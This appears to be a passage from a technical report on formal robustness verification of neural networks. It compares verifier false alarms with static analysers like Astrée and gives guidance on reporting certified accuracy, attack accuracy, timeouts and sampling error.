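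Google sets stricter limits. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), checks shown during code review must have less than 10% "effective false positives", which are warnings that developers see but do not act on. A check that can stop a program from compiling must have none. If users mark too many of an analyser's results as not useful, Google switches the analyser off until its author improves it.

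These limits apply to the share of warnings that are false, which is one minus alarm precision. The flagged share *q* is instead a share of all unattacked inputs. To keep false warnings below 20% of all warnings at the illustrative attack rates above, the detector would have to flag no more than one unattacked input in 80,000, but it flags at least one in 25 even on MNIST.

The comparison is a little unfair to the detector, because programmers fix bugs in their own code and can ignore a tool that annoys them, whereas a security reviewer's job is to examine alarms. Tolerance for false positives also depends on what is at stake and how easy the warnings are to check. When Christakis and Bird asked developers whether they would be more willing to deal with false positives in warnings that are easy to dismiss or in warnings about critical code, 55% chose the easy ones. The developers split almost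 evenly on whether to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real problems.

A failed certificate is hard to dismiss because it comes with no explanation. The Google article describes a check that drew about one complaint a week, even though its warnings were always right. The complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message to state the actual rule. A reviewer who sees only "not certified" doesn't know where to look. If an attack on the same input changed the model's answer, the reviewer would at least learn which other class is nearby, though not whether anyone had tampered with the input.

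### Sound analysers with almost no false alarms

Sound analysis can produce few false alarms in practice. Astrée uses abstract interpretation to prove that C programs contain no run-time errors, such as division by zero. An early version raised 1,200 false alarms on a control program of 132,000 lines. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues reduced the number to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program, in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003).

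They did this by specialising the tool. They began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume nearly every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms to their causes and added abstract domains for the calculations responsible, such as digital filters. One improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 the tool proved the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software free of run-time errors, with no false alarms, in 80 minutes on an ordinary computer.

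Even a small percentage of false alarms was too high for this purpose. According to the same page, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations to check. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a rate of 5% on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years of manual proof. These rates are percentages of the operations checked, much as the false-positive rate for robust inputs is a percentage of those inputs.

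Engineers at Airbus then tested whether ordinary users could get similar results. Souyris and Delmas, *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, describes a program of about 200,000 lines, on which the first analysis raised 467 alarms. Adjusting general settings reduced these to 327. Many came from one widely used interpolation function, where Astrée reported a possible division by zero. The engineers could see from the code and its tables that the divisor was never zero. They set Astrée to analyse each position in the table separately, which left 11 alarms in the whole program, some of them correct. Further work removed the last false alarms.

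This success has limits even for conventional software. *INS*, a project page of the French national research agency (ANR), describes an extension of Astrée to aircraft software whose tasks run asynchronously. After four years, the prototype could analyse a program of 1.6 million lines but still raised many alarms.

An engineer cannot read a neural network's weights and see why a particular alarm must be false, as Souyris and Delmas could with the interpolation function. But developers can retrain the network to suit the verifier, although this usually reduces its accuracy. Blanchet and colleagues did not have that option because they were not allowed to change the flight software to suit their analyser.

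### Counterexamples that are real but harmless

A correct alarm can still be unimportant in practice. In Souyris and Delmas's example from the aircraft program, one line converted a large unsigned number into a signed one. Astrée's warning was correct because the C standard leaves the result to the compiler, but most compilers handle the conversion without trouble. The engineers could remove the warning by rewriting the constant.

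During one week in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from the tool FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

For image classifiers, a change within the radius may make the picture ambiguous. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues) shows a handwritten 0 that already looks somewhat like a 6. α,β-CROWN found an altered version that the network classifies as a 6, and a person might also read it as a 6. The paper calls such a counterexample a false positive, but by this report's definition the alarm is correct, because the network's answer does change.

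To estimate how often this happens, they used a group of other classifiers in place of a human judge and accepted a label if about 30% of the classifiers chose it. By this test, 6.9% of the counterexamples on MNIST and 1.95% on CIFAR-10 were harmless. Those percentages match only the first network and radius in each of their tables. Over all the networks and radii tested, the counts give 5.7% on MNIST and 3.4% on CIFAR-10.

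They also checked the first MNIST network's counterexamples by hand at a radius of 0.03. The group of classifiers had made mistakes in both directions. After correction, 79 of the 695 counterexamples were harmless, or 11.4%. The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its counts. On CIFAR-10, the manual check found that 5.7% were harmless.

An input with a harmless counterexample may also have a worse one within the same radius. Afzal and colleagues tested this by searching again while allowing the network to give any label that the group of classifiers accepted for the original image. On the same MNIST network, the number of images with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, and the number of verified images rose by 13. Only 22 of the new counterexamples were harmless. The verifier therefore seems to have found a harmful counterexample for most of the images whose first one was harmless.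 In this experiment, ambiguous images explain only a small part of the number of alarms.

In control systems, a counterexample may describe a situation that never occurs. For example, the property might cover combinations of speed, altitude and temperature that no aircraft could reach. Souyris and Delmas handle the equivalent problem in program analysis by giving the analyser facts about the program's environment. The proof stays sound as long as those facts are true, so engineers have to justify them separately.

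### The case that certification is impractical

The objections are most serious for large public services that classify images. If the detector flags a third of honest inputs, the operator has to refuse them or pay people to classify them. Because so few users are attackers, almost every refusal affects an innocent user. Better verifiers cannot solve this, because many of the flagged inputs really are close to a decision boundary.

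The operator also gives up accuracy, because certifiably trained models misclassify more unaltered inputs than the best ordinary classifiers do. Most models that verifiers can handle are also small compared with those in commercial use. An operator who wants a guarantee must therefore use a weaker model and reject many of its answers.

The certificate covers only changes within a chosen radius, and real attackers may make other changes. Wong and Kolter cite researchers who fooled a face-recognition system with specially made glasses, and others who fooled image classifiers with simple rotations and shifts. The glasses change some pixels by far more than 2/255, and a slight rotation can do the same along sharp edges. Even a detector with no false positives would offer no guarantee against either attack.

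This last objection is more about the choice of radius than about verification. A verifier can analyse other sets of inputs if someone can describe them precisely. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's new specification format handles nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks. But nobody has a complete description of the ways to make a stop sign misleading, and a larger set of permitted changes would produce more alarms of both kinds.

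### The case that it is practical

The case for certification starts with models that have few inputs. A developer can divide the whole operating range into boxes and analyse each one before release, when the analysis doesn't have to finish in milliseconds. The boxes also have a physical meaning, so if a speed sensor is accurate to within 1%, engineers can use 1% as the radius instead of choosing one for a benchmark.

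ACAS Xu, with its five inputs, is the standard example. In the 2026 competition, tools proved or refuted every one of its properties. The remaining alarms reflect the networks' actual behavior, so a tighter analysis would not remove them.

In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban considers a similar problem, in which networks replace a slower calculation of braking distance and help decide whether an aircraft has enough runway to land. The example is a toy network with 12 hidden neurons and six inputs, including weight, speed and wind.

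Interval analysis raises a false alarm on it. The required answer holds if the difference between two network outputs is positive, but the computed range for that difference runs from −6,171 to 5,000. The difference reaches the lower end only if one hidden neuron outputs 1,054 while another outputs 191. With the published weights, an extreme input that brings the first neuron to 818 brings the second neuron to 0, and the difference between the two network outputs is then about 1,270.

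Urban also tested whether changing one particular input could alter the recommendation. The table shows how much of the input space each method could analyse and how long it took. "Linear bounds" come from DeepPoly, a close relative of CROWN, and the combined method adds symbolic expressions. Both methods split the inputs that most influence the output.

| Smallest box width | Measure | Intervals | Linear bounds | Combined |
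|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input space analysed | 46.9% | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| 1 | Time | 0.08 s | 0.11 s | 0.12 s |
| 0.5 | Input space analysed | 76.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Time | 8.88 s | 1.61 s | 1.61 s |

The tighter methods were also faster with the smaller boxes because they needed fewer splits. This is encouraging, but the network had only 12 hidden neurons, so the result is weak evidence about any network that an aircraft manufacturer would install.

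The analysis did find a real counterexample on a version of the network with a shorter runway. Five of the six inputs stay fixed, each at one end of its range, and moving the sixth from one end to the other changes the recommendation. At the point where the recommendation changes, the published weights give a braking distance about 0.15 longer than the runway length of 1,864, or 15 centimetres if the unit is metres. Requiring the recommendation never to change would be pointless, because any system that switches between "land" and "go around" has inputs near the switch. Engineers need to ask whether the switch happens at a safe distance.

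A fallback reduces the impact of the remaining false positives. Suppose a manufacturer has proved the network safe on 90% of its operating range. The aircraft can use the network there and the original, slower calculation elsewhere. Checking whether an input falls in a proven box takes almost no time. A false positive then adds some computation, which is far less disruptive than a human review or a refused landing. This works only if the fallback is safe and fast enough, and the switch between the two systems also needs testing.

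Offline proof also fits how the aviation industry already works. Urban and Miné describe how manufacturers use sound analysers alongside tests and reviews to satisfy certification rules, and how a 2010s revision of the software standard made it easier to count formal proofs as evidence. In one set of tools, solvers proved 95% of the conditions automatically, and people worked on the rest with the prover. An incomplete automatic proof is therefore acceptable if engineers have another way to settle what remains. For neural networks, the alternatives include a slower complete verifier, a smaller operating range and a fallback.

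### Comparing the applications

Remaining-life estimation falls between aircraft control and image classification. A model predicts how long a part such as a bearing will last from sensor readings. Its output is a number, so a useful property might limit how far the estimate can rise when each reading changes by no more than the sensor's error. A window of readings from many sensors can contain far more than six values, so it is harder to cover the whole input space. But the maintenance decision can usually wait for hours, and a mechanic can inspect the part if the proof fails.

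| Application | Number of inputs | Likely place for the proof | Cost of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | Before release, over flight ranges | A region without a proof |
| Braking distance (toy network) | 6 | Before release, over the operating range | Use of the slower calculation |
| Remaining life | One per sensor reading in the window | Before release, or before each maintenance decision | An early inspection |
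| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | On test images, or on each new image | A lower claimed figure, or a refusal |
| Vision transformer | Thousands | On test images | A lower claimed figure |

Unlike the aviation models, image classifiers have an input space, here 3,072 pixel values, that is too large to divide into boxes small enough to analyse one by one, so each proof covers only inputs close to one picture. There is also usually no conventional program that can classify the picture when the network's answer lacks a certificate, so either a person must classify it or the system must decline to answer.

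Transformers are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the competition's vision-transformer images undecided, and a detector that had to run in milliseconds would probably certify far fewer. Commercial language models are many times larger, and it isn't obvious what a radius around a sentence would mean, because replacing one word can reverse the sentence's meaning.

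## Reporting precision on public datasets

Working out how many false positives a verifier might have requires both the certified accuracy and the attack accuracy on the same images. Comparing results from different papers requires further details, such as the time limit. Papers often leave out some of this information.

### A template for one model

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports results for a CIFAR-10 model trained with MTL-IBP and evaluated with MN-BaB, a complete verifier that uses branch and bound. The table fills in a reporting template for this model.

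| Item | Example | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and number of inputs | CIFAR-10 test set, 10,000 images | Counts and sampling error |
| Norm and radius | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Which other results are comparable |
| Clean accuracy | 78.82% | Misclassified without an attack: 21.18% |
| Attack accuracy | 67.69% | Successfully attacked: 11.13% |
| Attack, steps and restarts | PGD and MN-BaB's own search; numbers not in the main results | Whether a stronger attack might lower the attack accuracy |
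| Certified accuracy, cheap verifier | Not in the main results | How many certificates the complete verifier adds |
| Certified accuracy, complete verifier | 64.41% | Lower limit on the robust share |
| Undecided | 3.28% | Most false positives possible: 328 |
| Time limit | 1,000 seconds per image | Longest time spent on undecided images: 91 hours |
| Hardware | Not in the main results | Whether time limits are comparable |

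MN-BaB certified 6,441 images. Another 3,231 are known not to be robust, and the remaining 328 are undecided. By the formulas given earlier, alarm precision is at least 90.8% and the false-positive rate is at most 4.8%.

De Palma and colleagues provide the figures missing here for their own MTL-IBP model, but their main results don't include its attack accuracy. At the same radius, branch and bound certified 63.24% of the images, and the better of CROWN and interval bounds certified 51.35%. At least 6,324 images were therefore robust, and the faster analysis missed 1,189 of these, so its false-positive rate was at least 18.8%. Interval bounds alone certified none of the images. Because fast methods can differ this much on the same model, a report should name the one it used.

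### Missing or weak attacks

Without attack accuracy, a reader cannot tell whether a low certified accuracy is due to the model or the verifier. Mao and colleagues report a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model with a certified accuracy of about zero at 2/255 and an attack accuracy of 72.41%. Their IBP model has a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an attack accuracy of 56.10%. A better verifier could add at most 11 certificates for the IBP model, but might add thousands for the PGD-trained one.

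The figure of "about zero" comes from only ten images, none of which MN-BaB could certify within 1,000 seconds. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true share of up to about 26% (at 95% confidence). The figure is probably still about right, because the adversarially trained network described earlier had a certified accuracy of only 1.2% on 500 images.

A weak attack makes the gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy look larger than it is. Murray attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images using PGD with 100 steps and 5 restarts, which changed the network's answer on 3,148. With the same number of steps and restarts, two methods from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, changed the answer on 3,342 images, including all 3,148 that PGD had changed. With PGD alone, the other 194 images would have counted as possible false positives, raising the highest possible false-positive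 rate from 31% to about 33%.

Readers should be wary when a report names an attack without its steps and restarts. Mao and colleagues list 8 steps and 3 restarts for this radius, but these are training settings, and the test attack may have used others. They also tested adversarially trained models with AutoAttack and certifiably trained ones using PGD with MN-BaB's search. They found the two attacks similarly strong, but attack accuracies in the same column of their results come from different attacks.

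Reporting attack accuracy for two attack budgets would help. If accuracy is noticeably lower at the larger budget, the attack is probably still missing harmful changes.

### Changing the denominator

Certified accuracy is normally a share of all test inputs. Dividing by a smaller group gives a higher figure and can reverse a ranking, as it does for two of the CTBench models at 2/255:

| Certified images as a share of | MTL-IBP | IBP |
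|---|---|---|
| All images | 64.41% | 55.99% |
| Correctly classified images | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| Images that withstand the attack | 95.2% | 99.8% |

The IBP model looks better in the last two rows, although it has 842 fewer certified images. This is because it classifies fewer images correctly, and the smaller denominators in those rows exclude the images it misclassifies.

The last row is still useful for judging the verifier, because subtracting its value from 100% gives the highest possible false-positive rate, but that value shouldn't be called certified accuracy.

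If a paper reports a certified accuracy above the clean accuracy, its denominator must be smaller than the full set of images, because certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy when both are shares of all images. For example, dividing by only the correctly classified images would give the MTL-IBP model a certified accuracy of 81.7%, which is higher than its clean accuracy of 78.82%. Multiplying the two recovers the usual figure of 64.41%. The smaller denominator is harder to spot in a model with 90% clean accuracy and 45% certified accuracy, where it gives a plausible 50%, so only the paper's definition can show which denominator it used.

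The denominator also affects alarm precision. Leaving out the 2,118 images that the MTL-IBP model misclassifies without an attack lowers its guaranteed alarm precision from 90.8% to 77.2%.

### Timeouts counted as unsafe

For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 in the 2026 competition, 39.72% of the images have no certificate, but only 25.39% are known not to be robust. The other 14.33% are timeouts. Reporting the whole 39.72% as "unsafe" would count every alarm as correct, so the verifier would appear to have an alarm precision of 100%.

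Reports that count undecided inputs as not robust usually have only two categories, such as "robust" and "not robust", that add up to 100%. The term "certified error" can be misread in the same way. Mao and colleagues define it as one minus certified accuracy, so it includes undecided inputs and is only an upper limit on the share of inputs that are not robust.

It also helps to report why inputs are undecided. More time may resolve a timeout, but it won't change an "unknown" from an incomplete verifier that has already finished. A third cause is a solver that fails to converge, which accounted for some of the missing certificates in the experiments by Maleki and colleagues.

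Time limits also need explanation. De Palma and colleagues allowed 1,800 seconds per image, but their verifier could stop much earlier if it seemed likely to run out of time. Melis and colleagues set an overall limit of 1,000 seconds, of which branch and bound could use at most 400. They also report total time, which is harder to misread. Certifying their CIFAR-10 model at 2/255 took about 72 hours on part of an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, roughly ten times as long as training it.

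A verifier can do more work within the same time limit on faster hardware. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on Nvidia H100 processors, handling as many cases at once as fitted in memory, which was 1,024 for their standard CIFAR-10 network. Some of the images they certified might have timed out on a smaller processor.

### Choosing which model to report

Reporting a single model per method hides the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, as the two MTL-IBP models above show. De Palma and colleagues' model has higher clean accuracy than the CTBench model (80.11% against 78.82%) but lower certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues say they aimed for the highest certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. According to Kaulen and colleagues, most papers don't disclose what they tuned for.

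The computation that verification requires can also limit which models appear in a comparison. For this reason, on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks trained with a weight α of at least 0.05. They acknowledge that this restriction favoured one of their three training losses, and they suspect that smaller weights would have given better results.

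Another problem is choosing a model on the same images later used to measure its accuracy. De Palma and colleagues say they tuned on the evaluation sets because this seemed to be standard practice. The chosen model's measured accuracy is then partly due to luck. Suppose a search tries 300 settings that all have a true certified accuracy of 64%. On 10,000 images, chance moves each measured result by about half a percentage point. If these errors were independent, the best of the 300 would look about 1.4 points better than it is. The inflation is smaller in practice because models tend to fail on the same images.

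Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect of this practice on CIFAR-10. They randomly set aside 20% of the training images as a validation set, repeated their search for good settings on those images, and measured the chosen models on the test set. The Pareto fronts tuned on the test set strictly dominated the new ones for all four training methods at 2/255, and almost always dominated them at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

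Some of the difference may come from setting aside a fifth of the training images, which could lower accuracy unless the final models were retrained on the full set. But the result is in the direction one would expect from tuning on the test set, and using a validation set avoids that problem.

Researchers can also pick a lucky result by choosing among random seeds. Mao and colleagues note that the earlier results they compare against were the best of three training runs, whereas CTBench used the same fixed seed for every experiment. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the models from their Pareto fronts with three seeds, some were worse than others on both measures, so those models had been on the front partly by luck.

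### Why solved competition problems do not measure precision

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track of the 2026 competition, or 94%. This is not its alarm precision, because a problem counts as solved whether the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample. The solved share is therefore the share of problems that are not undecided, apart from any wrong answers.

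Two tools can solve the same share of problems but have very different false-positive rates. Suppose each leaves 10 of 100 problems undecided. If the first certifies 80 and finds counterexamples for 10, its false-positive rate is at most 11%. If the second, on a different set of problems, certifies 10 and finds counterexamples for 80, its rate could be as high as 50%.

The choice of problems matters even more. The vision-transformer benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe contains only images that neither PGD nor a fast verifier could settle. α,β-CROWN certified 123 of the 200 images and left 77 uncertified, so its false-positive rate on this set could be as high as 38.5%. Its alarm precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because no harmful change is known for any of those 77.

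The same verifier would look much better on the full test set. The following counts are invented, apart from the share of hard images that the verifier certifies:

| 10,000 test images | Number |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 4,000 |
| Successfully attacked | 1,500 |
| Certified by the fast verifier | 3,500 |
| Hard images certified by α,β-CROWN | 615 |
| Hard images left undecided | 385 |

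On the full set, the false-positive rate is at most 8.6% and alarm precision is at least 93.5%. The verifier performs the same on hard images as before, but the full set also includes the easy ones.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark was filtered differently. Its designers removed the images that CROWN could certify but kept some with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the set, to help expose wrong proofs. SuperSimple's PGD attack alone solved 33 of the 200 problems (16.5%) by finding counterexamples. If the designers had kept twice as many images with adversarial examples, SuperSimple would probably have solved a larger share of the benchmark without any improvement in its proofs.

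Benchmark designers can also adjust the property instead of the inputs. For a power grid benchmark, they changed the perturbation size and the permitted violation depending on whether PGD could easily find a counterexample.

These filters make sense for a competition, since problems that every tool can solve don't help to rank the tools. The final scores are also relative, so the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however many problems it leaves unsolved. To estimate precision from such a benchmark, a reader would need to know how many inputs each filter removed, or see results on an unfiltered sample.

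### Sampling error

Verification is slow, so many experiments use only part of the test set. If *n* randomly chosen images give a certified accuracy of *p*, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For example, *Veriphi* (2026), which combines attacks with verification, uses 512 random test images at each radius and allows up to 60 seconds for each image. De Palma and colleagues used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to study how α affects accuracy, and the first 100 images of a validation set for a related experiment. The table shows the margins for these and other sample sizes if certified accuracy is 66%.

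| Images | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.3 |
| 200 | ±6.6 |
| 512 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 |

With 200 images, a measured 66% is compatible with a true figure from about 59% to 73%. Most differences between recent training methods are far smaller than that range. Even the full test set leaves a margin of almost one percentage point if the claim is about new images of the same kind. These margins don't include the variation from retraining a model with another seed.

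The undecided share is even harder to measure on a small sample. If 7 of 200 images are undecided, the measured share is 3.5%, but the true share could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 7%. This makes the limits on the false-positive rate just as uncertain.

Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than these margins suggest, because models tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certifiably trained MNIST models at a radius of 0.3. All six had certificates for 9,180 of the 10,000 images, compared with the 6,816 expected if their failures had been independent. For 452 images, none of the six had a certificate.

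Suppose one model is certified on 660 of 1,000 images and another on 640. If the results came from separate samples, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a margin of error of ±4.2 points and could easily be due to chance. But if both models were tested on the same images, and 40 were certified only for the first model and 20 only for the second, the margin falls to ±1.5 points and the difference is probably real. Readers can do this calculation only if researchers publish the result for each image, which takes a file of 1,000 short lines.
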